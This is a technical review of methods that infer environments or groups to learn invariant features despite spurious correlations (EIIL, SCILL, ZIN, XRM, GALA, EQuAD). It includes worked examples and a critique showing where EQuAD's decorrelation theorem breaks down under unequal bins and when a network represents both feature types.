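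The method depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, it worked better with a reference model that had not finished training, probably because networks learn the background early. Creager and colleagues also varied the label noise in the coloured digits. Above 20% noise, ERM relies on colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM. Below 10%, ERM relies on shape and performs well, but EIIL then treats shape as the feature to remove and fails. With a reference model built to use only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level.

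### When label proportions mislead the test

A split that strongly violates invariance is not always useful. Creager and colleagues describe a simpler version of the second step, which sorts examples into bins by the reference model's output and separates the two labels within each bin. They note that the best split is not unique. One such split could put every cow in one environment and every camel in the other. Both the background and an imperfect shape detector would then violate invariance as much as possible.

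Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, proposed two criteria that inferred groups must meet:

- **Label balance:** every group has the same label proportions.
- **Falsity exposure:** if some function of the spurious features has the same relation to the label in every group, that function must carry no information about the label.

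A constructed example shows what goes wrong without them. Suppose someone divides 1,000 pictures into these groups:

| | Group 1: cows | Group 1: camels | Group 2: cows | Group 2: camels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 320 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Sand | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 |

Cows make up 68% of group 1 and 32% of group 2. Suppose also that a shape detector recognises each animal 80% of the time, whatever the background. An invariance test compares the share of cows at each value of a feature between the groups. The last two columns show the same test after weighting each picture by P(y)/P(y | g), where g is its group. This weight is 0.74 for the more common animal in a group and 1.56 for the other, so each animal makes up half of each weighted group.

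| Share of cows among pictures | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 1, weighted | Group 2, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On grass | 80% | 80% | 65% | 89% |
| On sand | 20% | 20% | 11% | 35% |
| Detected as cows | 89% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Detected as camels | 35% | 11% | 20% | 20% |

Without weights, the background passes the test and the shape detector fails. With weights, the results are reversed.

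The shape detector fails without weights because equal error rates conflict with equal reliability, as Chouldechova proved. Chen, Xiong and colleagues proved a similar result for inferred groups, assuming that invariant and spurious features are independent once the label is known, as they are, for example, when the label causes both.

### A second spurious feature

Equal label proportions are not enough if there are several spurious features. Chen, Xiong and colleagues demonstrated this with digits that have both a colour and a small black patch in one of two corners. In training, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and the patch 70%. A reference model that uses both will follow colour whenever the two disagree, so splitting the data by whether that model is right separates the images by whether colour agrees with the label. The patch still agrees with the label 70% of the time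 in both groups, so it looks invariant.

The SCILL method divides the data into groups in which the reference model's prediction is independent of the label. It starts with all the examples in one group and compares the reference model's average log-odds for the two labels. If a t-statistic for the difference exceeds a threshold, it splits the group at the median prediction and repeats the test on each half.

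If the reference model captures all the spurious information, no spurious feature predicts the label within a stratum. A spurious feature that has the same relation to the label in every stratum must then be uninformative, which satisfies falsity exposure. For the digits with patches, an ideal reference model would give four strata, one for each combination of colour and patch, with predicted label probabilities of 95%, 79%, 21% and 5%.

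Label proportions differ sharply between strata, so SCILL applies the weights P(y)/P(y | g) before adding an invariance penalty. With a single binary background, the strata are the pictures on grass and those on sand, and the weights are 0.56 and 5, the same ones Puli and colleagues would use. SCILL extends that reweighting to unrecorded nuisances, if a model has learned them. Chen, Xiong and colleagues proved that if the reference model uses only spurious features, and uses them optimally, the best solution satisfies independence within each label.

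The table shows test accuracy in per cent on the digits with patches, where colour and patch no longer predict the label. All methods except ERM use the IRMv1 penalty. The two columns differ in the data that Chen, Xiong and colleagues used to choose the hyperparameters.

| Groups | Tuned on training distribution | Tuned on test distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 50.6 | 54.5 |
| EIIL | 50.6 | 63.6 |
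| Exact split by agreement | 50.7 | 63.9 |
| SCILL without weights | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| SCILL | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| SCILL with exact strata | 61.1 | 70.2 |
| Best possible | 75 | 75 |

Without the weights, using the strata did no better than ERM. Even a small error in the weights matters. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, misstating one label's proportion by a factor of 1.2 lowered the result from 70.2% to 65.4%, and a factor of 2 lowered it to 59.4%. SCILL depends less on test data than EIIL does. When Chen, Xiong and colleagues tuned both on held-out training data with the groups' weights, SCILL reached 67.5%, while EIIL fell to 51.0%.

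The theory does not fully explain why the exact split by agreement did so badly. An ideal classifier using shape and patch would follow shape whenever the two disagreed, because shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and the patch only 70%. It would be too confident when they agreed, but would still be right 75% of the time in the test. The networks presumably relied on the patch more than the ideal classifier would because they recognised the digits imperfectly.

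The advantage was smaller on language data. Chen, Xiong and colleagues trained models on MultiNLI sentence pairs and tested them on HANS, a collection in which word overlap no longer indicates that one sentence follows from the other. EIIL's two groups had very different label proportions: the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Accuracy on HANS was 64.9% for ERM, 65.4% for EIIL and 69.1% for SCILL, all tuned on the training distribution. But two earlier methods that used the same reference model without forming groups reached 69.2% and 69.1%. The reference model relied on hand-written measures of word overlap, so its designers already knew which feature was spurious.

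### Two explanations for the same data

EIIL and SCILL both assume that the reference model has learned the spurious feature, but pooled data alone cannot confirm this. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates why with two versions of the coloured digits. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

| Version | Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
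| Original | Shape (invariant) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Original | Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Reversed | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Reversed | Colour (invariant) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Once the environments are pooled, the two versions are identical. Shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of the images, only shape agrees in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that sees only the images and labels must treat both versions alike, so it cannot find the invariant feature in both. The experiments showed the consequences for test accuracy, in per cent:

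| Method | Environments given | Original | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Lin and colleagues proved more generally that, for any pooled distribution with a spurious feature, a process with a different set of invariant features can produce the same data.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, extended the argument to graphs, which are networks of nodes and links such as molecules. In their model, each graph joins an invariant piece to a spurious one. They also proved that, even when the environments are known, no algorithm can tell the two pieces apart if the spurious piece relates to the label identically in every available environment, because the pieces could exchange roles without changing the data available to the algorithm. Separating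 them requires an environment in which the spurious piece's relation to the label changes.

In simulations from *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two different sets of features were invariant across two environments. Adding a third environment left only one invariant set, and the model's probability then concentrated on it. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) likewise finds that recovering the invariant features is statistically impossible when the environments are not diverse enough.

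### Assumptions that break the tie

Chen, Bian and colleagues propose two assumptions. *Variation sufficiency* requires the relation between each spurious piece and the label to change between at least two training environments. *Variation consistency* is meant to ensure that the same piece, invariant or spurious, is more strongly related to the label in every training environment.

Variation consistency does not by itself resolve the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, although the GALA paper says that it does. Colour is the stronger feature in every environment of both the original and the reversed digits, so both versions satisfy both assumptions, yet their pooled data are identical. The proof for GALA also requires that the spurious pieces in the two groups GALA compares share no information once the label is known. An assistant model produces these groups, so the knowledge missing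 from the pooled data has to come from the choice of that model.

GALA separates the graphs that the assistant model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. It then looks for the piece that graphs with the same label have most in common across the two groups. Chen, Bian and colleagues tested it on four datasets of graphs with three possible labels. With a correlation strength of 0.7 for the invariant piece and 0.9 for the spurious one, GALA reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for ERM and 39.7% for EIIL. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, GALA reached 84.3% and ERM 77.3%. GALA was therefore more accurate than ERM whichever piece was stronger. But no two of the datasets had the same strengths swapped between the invariant and spurious pieces, so the experiment did not test the case in which no method can succeed on both datasets.

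Lin and colleagues instead add information to the data. Their method, ZIN, forms environments from an auxiliary variable such as the time or place of a photograph. It looks for the division by that variable that most increases an invariance penalty, while training the representation to reduce the penalty. Two conditions are necessary and sufficient in their setting, apart from some technical assumptions:

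- No division by the auxiliary variable changes how the label depends on the invariant features.
- For every spurious feature, some division changes how the label depends on it.

The first condition fails if the division into environments can depend on the label, since all the cows could then be put in one environment. EIIL violates this condition because it can assign each labelled example to any environment.

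In one simulation, the spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second. ZIN, which was given the time of each example, had a worst-case test accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL.

ZIN's accuracy on real data depends on the choice of auxiliary variable. For photographs of celebrities in which gender was spuriously correlated with smiling, ZIN used other annotations as auxiliary variables, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses. Its worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as ERM's, and 67.3% with seven. When ZIN classified land cover from satellite data, its accuracy on a new continent was 66.1% with location as the auxiliary variable and 62.5% with climate. Climate helps to predict land cover directly, so it violates the first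 condition.

### Cross-mistakes

Methods that use a biased model's mistakes have to stop training it before it memorises the exceptions to the spurious correlation. Choosing when to stop usually requires a validation set with group labels, which is the information that is missing. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which compared corrections based on true and inferred groups, questions whether someone who did not already know about the confounder could reproduce the results.

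Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, avoid this problem by training two networks, each on a random half of the data. Each network also makes predictions for the half it has not trained on, where it cannot rely on memory. When such a prediction disagrees with an example's label, the algorithm replaces the label with the prediction with probability

(p − 1/n)·n/(n − 1),

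where p is the network's confidence and n is the number of classes. With two classes, a disagreement at 90% confidence changes the label 80% of the time. Many cows on sand thus become "camels" in the training data, and both networks come to rely more heavily on the background.

XRM selects the hyperparameters that cause the most label changes. It then returns to the original labels and puts an example in the second environment if either network misclassifies it. The same rule works for validation data, so later steps need no human annotations. The table gives group DRO's worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

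| Dataset | Labels only | Human groups | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Coloured digits | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |

On the coloured digits, group DRO fails with the original environments because colour predicts the label well in both. XRM's groups isolate the images where colour and label disagree. But XRM's groups did not match human-annotated groups with every training method. When Pezeshki and colleagues discarded examples until the groups were equal in size, XRM's groups gave 77.7% on Waterbirds and 44.6% on CivilComments, compared with 87.1% and 71.1% for human-annotated groups.

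XRM identifies the spurious feature by assuming that networks learn it more easily than the invariant one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption on the original and reversed digits. XRM followed by group DRO had a test accuracy of 71% on the original version, compared with 37% for ERM. On the reversed version, where the easily learned colour is the invariant feature, it reached 57%, compared with 85% for ERM. The pooled training data are the same in both versions, so they could not have shown which method to use.

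## Graph classifiers with equal and symmetric bins: a decorrelation theorem and its failure under imbalance

XRM relies on the spurious feature being easy to learn. In molecules, size gives another clue to which part is spurious. A molecule's graph has atoms as nodes and bonds as links. A small group of atoms often determines the property of interest. For example, *Semi-Supervised GCN for learning Molecular Structure-Activity Relationships* (2022) notes that adding a hydroxyl group (one oxygen and one hydrogen atom) to hexane produces 1-hexanol, which dissolves better in water. The rest of a molecule, its *scaffold*, is usually much larger. If most of the known drugs against some protein share a scaffold, that scaffold predicts activity in the training data but not among molecules built on other scaffolds.

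Yao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax*, used this difference in size in a method called EQuAD, which has three steps:

1. **Encoding:** learn a representation of the larger part of each graph, without using the labels.
2. **Quantifying:** measure how well this representation predicts each graph's label.
3. **Decorrelation:** train a new network on the labels, with a penalty based on those predictions.

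Some earlier graph methods needed the spurious feature to be strongly related to the label, and others needed it to be weakly related. EQuAD's first step ignores the labels, so the strength of that relation should not matter. According to a theorem about the third step, the new network learns only invariant features if the examples of each label fall into bins of equal size, placed symmetrically around a score of 0.5.

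Treating the scaffold as spurious is a simplification. Moving the hydroxyl group from the end of a five-carbon chain to the middle makes the molecule more soluble, so the group's effect depends on its position. *MolSC* (2026) compares the effects of small groups across about 100,000 scaffolds. It reports that reversals in these effects reach 58.0% for IC50, the concentration at which a drug halves a target's activity, but are rare for simpler properties such as the number of hydrogen-bond donors. IC50 is one of the two activity measures in the drug data on which Yao and colleagues tested EQuAD. In such data the scaffold may be like the word "not", which Joshi and colleagues classify as a feature that can mislead on its own but is necessary for the right answer.

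### Learning the larger part

A graph neural network gives each node a vector, repeatedly updates it with information from neighbouring nodes, and combines the node vectors into a representation of the whole graph. EQuAD trains its first network by the *infomax* principle, which maximises

average over nodes i of I(hᵢ; h_G),

where hᵢ is the representation of node i, h_G is the representation of the graph, and I is mutual information. All nodes count equally, so a representation with limited room does best by describing the part that contains most of them.

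Theorem 4.1 of the EQuAD paper gives a condition on the sizes. Let C and S be the factors behind the invariant part G_c and the spurious part G_s, and suppose that they have equal entropy. Each node in G_c carries more information about C than about S, and the difference lies between δ_l and δ_r. Each node in G_s carries more information about S, with a difference in the same range. If

|G_s|/|G_c| > δ_r/δ_l,

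where |G_s| and |G_c| are the numbers of nodes, the theorem states that the best representation contains only S.

The proof starts from a representation in which some feature describes C and makes that feature describe S instead. This loses at most δ_r at each node of G_c and gains at least δ_l at each node of G_s, so the objective rises by at least

|G_s|·δ_l − |G_c|·δ_r,

which is positive under the condition. With 24 atoms in the scaffold, 4 in the functional group and differences between 0.2 and 1 bit, the gain is at least 4.8 − 4 = 0.8 bits. With 5 atoms in the functional group, the bound is −0.2 and the theorem no longer applies.

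This argument counts the information about S again for every feature that repeats it, whereas mutual information counts it once. If the representation already describes S and has room for another feature, describing C as well can only add information. It therefore follows that the representation contains *only* S only if it has room for just one of the two factors, or if the training procedure favours repetition. Yao and colleagues cite evidence that networks tend to encode the same feature repeatedly, but this is a fact about training and does not follow from the infomax objective.

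Their experiments support a weaker claim, that infomax favours the larger part of the graph. They used SPMotif, a synthetic dataset in which each graph joins a small motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) to a larger base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The motif determines the label, and the base is spurious. They trained an encoder by infomax, froze it, and trained a small classifier on its output using data in which the base no longer predicted the label. Test accuracy stayed below 40%, compared with 33% for guessing. An encoder trained in the ordinary way did much better, so it had encoded more information about the motif.

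They then reversed the sizes by shrinking the average base from 40 nodes to 12 and attaching ten motifs instead of one. Test accuracy rose from 40.3% to 62.1%, as the theorem would suggest, but remained below that of ordinary training.

For real molecules, nobody has marked which atoms are invariant, so the evidence is less direct. Classifiers trained on the infomax representations usually did much better on the training data than on validation data with a different distribution. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations mainly contain spurious features, but overfitting could produce the same gap. On one of the six drug datasets, the IC50 data split by scaffold, the gap was small because the classifiers did poorly even in training.

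### From representation to spurious score

The second step trains linear classifiers to predict the label from the infomax representations and converts their outputs into probabilities. An example's *spurious score* is the probability that such a classifier gives to the example's own label. The score is high when the scaffold is typical of that label and low when it is typical of another.

One representation may miss some spurious features, so Yao and colleagues trained 18 representations for each dataset, varying the number of layers, the width and the training time. They then selected the classifiers that scored *lowest* on validation accuracy or a similar measure. If the spurious relation changes in the validation data, a classifier that does badly there probably contains little invariant information. But a classifier that had learned nothing would also do badly, so low accuracy alone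 does not guarantee useful scores.

### The penalty

The third step starts again with an untrained network. Leaving out the weights that EQuAD gives to examples and classifiers, the loss is

L = L_label + λ·L_inv, with L_inv = −(1/N)·Σᵢ Σⱼ s_ij·log p_ij.

L_label is the cross-entropy with the true labels. For graph i and label j, s_ij is the spurious classifier's probability and p_ij is the new network's. Both losses use the same output p because EQuAD has a single output head for them.

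The aim is to maximise H(s | φ(X)), the uncertainty about the scores that remains once the representation is known. When this uncertainty is as large as possible, the representation is independent of the scores, which conflicts with accurate prediction whenever the spurious feature and the label are related. The theorem's balance assumption is meant to remove this relation.

Minimising a cross-entropy normally teaches a network to predict its targets, so it seems an odd way to achieve this aim. Yao and colleagues justify it with an example. Suppose that half the examples of one label have a score of 0.9 and the other half have 0.1. If the new network cannot tell the two halves apart, it must give them all the same output, and the output that minimises the penalty is 0.5, the prediction with the highest possible entropy. But the example assumes that the network cannot tell the two halves apart,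 which is what the theorem is supposed to prove.

### The theorem and its optimum

Theorem 5.1 generalises the example. It assumes that, for each label,

- the examples fall into 2K bins of equal size, according to their spurious scores;
- the bins form K pairs, whose mean scores lie at equal distances on opposite sides of 0.5.

The theorem then states that ordinary training with the penalty added has a unique optimum, where the representation equals the invariant features and is independent of the spurious ones.

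The first part of the proof shows that 0.5 is the best constant output for each pair of bins. The same calculation without the symmetry assumption shows which part of the condition matters. Take the examples with one label, and let bin b contain n_b of them with mean score m_b. If the network gives every one of these examples the same probability t of having its own label, their total penalty is

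−Σ_b n_b·[m_b·log t + (1 − m_b)·log(1 − t)].

Let N = Σ_b n_b, and let m̄ = (Σ_b n_b·m_b)/N be the mean score weighted by bin size. The penalty is then −N·[m̄·log t + (1 − m̄)·log(1 − t)], and its derivative with respect to t is

−N·[m̄/t − (1 − m̄)/(1 − t)].

This is zero only at t = m̄. The penalty is strictly convex in t, so the size-weighted mean score is the unique best constant output.

| Bins for one label | Best constant output |
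|---|---|
| 50% at 0.9, 50% at 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 80% at 0.6, 20% at 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 50% at 0.9, 50% at 0.3 | 0.60 |
| 90% at 0.9, 10% at 0.1 | 0.82 |

Equal and symmetric bins are therefore sufficient but not necessary for an optimum of 0.5. The second row has neither property and still gives 0.5, because its mean is 0.5. The third row has equal bins in asymmetric positions and gives 0.6.

The last row describes the cow and camel table, with the animal in place of the functional group and the background in place of the scaffold. A classifier that sees only the background gives 450 of the 500 cows a score of 0.9 and the other 50 a score of 0.1. The best constant output for cows is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The penalty now favours confidence in the label rather than a neutral output, and the background's reliability in training determines how much confidence. For most examples the score now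 agrees with the label, so the penalty reinforces the spurious association it was meant to remove.

Yao and colleagues recognise that imbalance can spoil the optimum. They also report that strongly biased data make training difficult in practice, because examples with typical spurious features dominate each small batch and the gradients keep pushing the network towards those features.

### Calibrated scores cannot be balanced

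The failure under imbalance is more general than the example suggests. The argument in this subsection is an inference from the definition of the scores and does not appear in the EQuAD paper.

Suppose there are two labels and the spurious classifier is calibrated, so that among examples to which it gives a probability p of "cow", a share p are cows. These cows have the score p, and the camels in the same group have the score 1 − p. The group's mean score is therefore

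p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)².

This is 0.5 only if p = 0.5, and otherwise it is larger. At p = 0.9 or 0.1, it is again 0.82. For both labels to have a mean score of 0.5, every group must have p = 0.5, so the spurious feature does not help predict the label. On the data for which the scores are calibrated, the theorem's condition can therefore hold only when there is no spurious association to remove.

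This is a serious restriction because EQuAD calibrates its scores. The condition can still hold if the scores come from one distribution and the penalty uses another. For example, a classifier could learn scores of 0.9 and 0.1 from the original table, and training could then give cows on grass and cows on sand equal total weight. Equal bins therefore have to come from a correction such as reweighting.

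In this example, the correction is the same as Puli and colleagues' reweighting, so it also makes background and label independent. Ordinary training is then less likely to rely on the background, and any benefit of the penalty would have to be in addition to this.

### Three labels

The neutral probability is 0.5 with two labels, but SPMotif has three, so it is 1/3 for each. The proof avoids this difficulty by considering only the probability of an example's own label and combining the other two labels. A constant output of 0.5 for the right label and 0.25 for each of the others satisfies the proof, but the right label is then twice as likely as either alternative.

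SPMotif shows how different the two conditions are. Each motif is paired with its typical base with probability b and with each of the other two bases with probability (1 − b)/2. If the labels are equally common and the scores are calibrated, a graph with its motif's typical base scores b and any other graph scores (1 − b)/2, so the mean score is b² + (1 − b)²/2.

| b | Score with typical base | Score with another base | Mean score |
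|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.815 |

When b = 1/3, the base gives no information about the label, but the mean is 1/3 and all the scores are below 0.5. The mean reaches 0.5 at b = 2/3, where the typical base is four times as common as either of the others. With three labels, a mean of 0.5 therefore indicates a substantial spurious association.

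These figures also help to explain a pattern in the SPMotif scores that Yao and colleagues plotted. At b = 0.8, the scores formed two clearly separated groups, roughly symmetric around 0.5. At b = 0.4, the groups were less distinct in some classes and lacked symmetry. Ideal scores would be 0.8 and 0.1 in the first case and 0.4 and 0.3 in the second. But the theorem requires groups of equal size as well as symmetric positions. At b = 0.8, the high-scoring group is four times as large as the other, so the mean is 0.66.

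### The three cases in the proof

Suppose now that the theorem's condition does hold, with two labels and equal bins at 0.9 and 0.1. The second part of the proof must show that a network trained on both losses will choose the invariant features. It compares three kinds of representation on a pair of bins with n examples each, counting errors instead of computing cross-entropy.

| Representation holds | Errors on labels | Errors on scores | Total loss |
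|---|---|---|---|
| Only C | 0 | n | λn |
| Only S | n | 0 | n |
| C with probability r, otherwise S | (1 − r)n | rn | (1 − r)n + λrn |

A representation that holds only C predicts every label correctly but cannot distinguish the two bins, so the proof counts half of the 2n examples as errors on the scores. A representation that holds only S matches the scores, but the scores favour the right label in only one of the bins. In the last row, the representation records either C or S for each example, chosen at random, so its total loss is a weighted average of the other two. If λ is below 1, C alone has the smallest total loss of the three.

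The count treats the two losses as if they had separate outputs. With a single output head, the network cannot both avoid label errors using C alone and reach the penalty's optimum, because the first requires an output that favours the right label and the second requires an output of 0.5, which favours neither.

The comparison also omits an obvious candidate, a representation that holds both C and S for every example. Networks commonly learn such representations, and Yao and colleagues found that they learn useful invariant features even under ordinary training on SPMotif, where the base is spurious. With separate output heads, this representation would match every label and every score, for a total loss of zero. With a shared head, it can match the label on every example, for a total loss of λn, the same as C alone. Even this tie would contradict uniqueness, and cross-entropy breaks it in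 favour of the representation that holds both.

### A representation that holds both

The following analysis uses EQuAD's training objective but is not a result from the paper. It ignores the example weights and assumes that both losses are averages over the same examples. Write y for the distribution that gives the true label probability 1. Since both losses use the same output p, they combine:

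−Σⱼ yⱼ·log pⱼ − λ·Σⱼ sⱼ·log pⱼ = −(1 + λ)·Σⱼ tⱼ·log pⱼ, with t = (y + λs)/(1 + λ).

Training with the penalty is therefore ordinary training with softened labels t. *Label smoothing*, a common technique for preventing overconfidence, has the same form. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) describes it as replacing each label with a weighted average of the label and a second distribution. The second distribution is usually uniform, so a network needs no further information about the input to match it. In EQuAD, the second distribution depends on the spurious feature, so a network can match it exactly only by using that feature.

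For any target t, the lowest possible cross-entropy is the entropy H(t), which the network reaches by outputting p = t. A representation that holds both C and S allows a separate output for each combination of animal and background, so its lowest loss is (1 + λ) times the average entropy of the targets. A representation that holds only C has to give all examples of a label the same output. The best such output is the average target, which makes the loss (1 + λ) times the entropy of that average.

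Entropy is strictly concave, so the average of the entropies is smaller than the entropy of the average unless all the targets are the same. Representing both features therefore gives a lower loss for every positive λ if the scores vary within a label. With λ = 0.1, for example, the target probability of "cow" is (1 + 0.09)/1.1 = 0.991 for a cow on grass and (1 + 0.01)/1.1 = 0.918 for a cow on sand. A network that doesn't represent the background has to output 0.955 for both.

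The table gives the lowest loss per example for equal bins at 0.9 and 0.1, using natural logarithms. For the random mixture, r is one half and the classifier's input indicates which feature it has received.

| Representation holds | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C | 0.203 | 0.676 | 1.125 |
| Only S | 0.760 | 0.986 | 1.222 |
| Random mixture | 0.481 | 0.831 | 1.173 |
| Both C and S | 0.184 | 0.568 | 0.887 |

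The proof is right about the three cases it considers. With these scores, C alone has a lower loss than S alone or the mixture until λ reaches 1.25. In general the threshold is 1/(2q − 1), where q is the higher of the two scores, so it approaches the proof's value of 1 as the scores approach 0 and 1. But the representation that contains both C and S has the lowest loss in every column.

Unequal bins don't change this ranking. On the original cow and camel table, with λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.092 for C alone, 0.358 for S alone and 0.082 for both. But imbalance weakens the protection against relying on the background alone, because the gap between S alone and C alone falls from 0.556 to 0.266.

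The same effect appears at the start of training. In Nagarajan and colleagues' four-point model with balanced data, the labels give the background no weight, but the scores give "cow" a probability of 0.9 on grass and 0.1 on sand, whatever the animal. The penalty therefore gives the background a positive weight at the first step, 0.8λ times the weight on shape.

EQuAD trains the encoder and the classifier to minimise the same cross-entropy, so the encoder learns to make the scores easier to predict. To maximise the uncertainty about the scores, as intended, the encoder would instead have to be trained to increase the classifier's loss, as in the adversarial training of Ganin and colleagues.

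### What is left of the uniqueness claim

The calculation for a constant output remains valid. If a network has no access to the spurious feature, balanced scores favour neither of two labels. C alone is also the best of the three kinds of representation in the proof when λ is below 1. But the theorem's claim that the optimum is unique and independent of the spurious features fails for any network that can represent both C and those features, even when the bins are perfectly balanced.

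This failure does not always lead to wrong predictions. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the softened label gives the true label a probability above one half when λ is below 1.25. A network that represents both features then classifies every familiar combination of animal and background correctly, and the background affects only its confidence. The risk is greater with unfamiliar backgrounds, as in the linear example of Ahuja and colleagues, where a previously harmless weight on the background caused errors once the background took a new value.

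It is also greater if the network recognises the invariant feature imperfectly. Suppose it identifies the animal correctly 80% of the time on balanced data. When it detects a camel in a picture with grass, the label is "cow" with probability 0.2, and the spurious classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.9. The average target for "cow" is (0.2 + 0.9λ)/(1 + λ), which exceeds one half once λ is above 0.75. The network's prediction then follows the background instead of the animal, and accuracy on the balanced data falls from 80% to 50%. Values of λ between 0.75 and 1 are within the range the proof allows.

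EQuAD uses much smaller values of λ in practice. Yao and colleagues searched between 0.001 and 0.1, and the example command in their released code uses 0.001. At λ = 0.1, the background would overrule the animal only if the network identified the animal correctly less than 54% of the time. At λ = 0.001, the two targets in the balanced example are 99.99% and 99.91%, and holding both features lowers the loss by only about 0.0002. Gradient descent may well fail to exploit such a small advantage. But the same calculation makes it hard to see how such a weak penalty could actively remove a spurious feature.

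Yao and colleagues also varied λ on five datasets. The best value was generally below 0.1, and performance fell sharply once λ reached 1, which they take as confirmation of their proof. Softening the labels would also be expected to reduce performance, because a larger λ makes the target depend more on the spurious score and less on the true label. The fall in performance therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. The proof also doesn't predict the advantage of values below 0.1, since its comparison favours C alone for every λ below 1.

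The same group partly acknowledges the problem in a later paper, *Learning Graph Invariance by Harnessing Spuriosity* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a successor called LIRS. Its penalty uses spurious groups within each label. In their proof, they do consider a representation that holds both kinds of feature. They reject it because it does not maximise the uncertainty about the scores, but this assumes that minimising the loss maximises that uncertainty. In a remark in the same appendix, they concede that a uniform output is only one way to minimise the penalty and that other solutions use spurious features.

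The remark suggests adding a term that pushes the predicted group probabilities towards uniform. Yao and colleagues report that such a term made little difference in their experiments, perhaps because graph datasets have few labels and simple node features. Even a perfectly uniform output would not prove independence, because LIRS predicts the groups with a separate output head. That head could ignore spurious features that the encoder kept and the label classifier used.

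Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, address the known problem that learned graph representations often keep spurious components. They propose to measure the information about the label that the invariant and spurious parts of a graph share. Ordinary mutual information does not separate this shared information from the information that only one part provides.

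## Reweighting and clustering as repairs for unequal bins

Real data rarely fall into the equal bins that EQuAD's theorem assumes. Yao and colleagues therefore give more weight in the penalty to graphs whose scaffold is unusual for their label. Their later method, LIRS, instead clusters the graphs of each label by their spurious features. EQuAD's weights can restore the balance exactly only if the spurious scores match the proportions in the data. On strongly biased graphs, most of EQuAD's advantage came from weighting the ordinary label loss, without the theorem's penalty.

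### A weight that falls as the score rises

EQuAD gives each graph the weight

w(s) = (1 − s^γ)/γ,

where s is the spurious score for the graph's own label and γ is a positive number chosen by tuning. At γ = 1 the weight is 1 − s. As γ approaches zero, it approaches −ln s, which favours low scores more strongly.

The calculations below apply this formula to the cow and camel table and are not from the EQuAD paper. Of the 500 cows, the 450 on grass have a score of 0.9 and the 50 on sand have a score of 0.1. At γ = 1, each cow on grass gets a weight of 0.1 and each cow on sand 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 45. The best constant output returns to 0.5, from 0.82 without weights. The last column of the table is for the same scores with 99% of the cows on grass.

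| γ | Weight at score 0.9 | Weight at score 0.1 | Best constant output, 90/10 bins | Best constant output, 99/1 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 1.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.37 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.17 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Near 0 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

To see when γ = 1 gives an exact repair, let the larger bin contain a share π of a label's examples, all with score m, and let the rest have score 1 − m. The weighted mean is 0.5 only if the two bins have the same total weight:

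π(1 − m) = (1 − π)m, which simplifies to π = m.

The majority bin's share must therefore equal its score. In the 99/1 case the share is 0.99 but the score is only 0.9, so the weights correct too little. If the scores were 0.99 and 0.01, γ = 1 would restore 0.5. Overconfident scores make the weights correct too much. With 90/10 bins and scores of 0.99 and 0.01, for example, the best constant output falls to 0.09.

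Calibration makes these weights correct, even though it also prevents the unweighted bins from balancing. If a share p of the pictures on some background are cows, calibrated scores give the cows there a total weight proportional to p(1 − p) and the camels the same total weight. The background then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, just as with weights computed from a recorded nuisance.

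Yao and colleagues tried only values of γ between 0.05 and 0.7, all of which would overcorrect on the 90/10 table. Smaller values make more sense with three labels. In SPMotif with a bias of b = 0.9, where each motif appears on its typical base 90% of the time, calibrated scores make base and label independent at a γ of about 0.35.

Even exact weights do not stop a network from lowering its loss by representing both the animal and the background. They also apply only to the penalty, so the label loss is still computed on 900 typical pictures and 100 exceptions and keeps its original bias towards the background.

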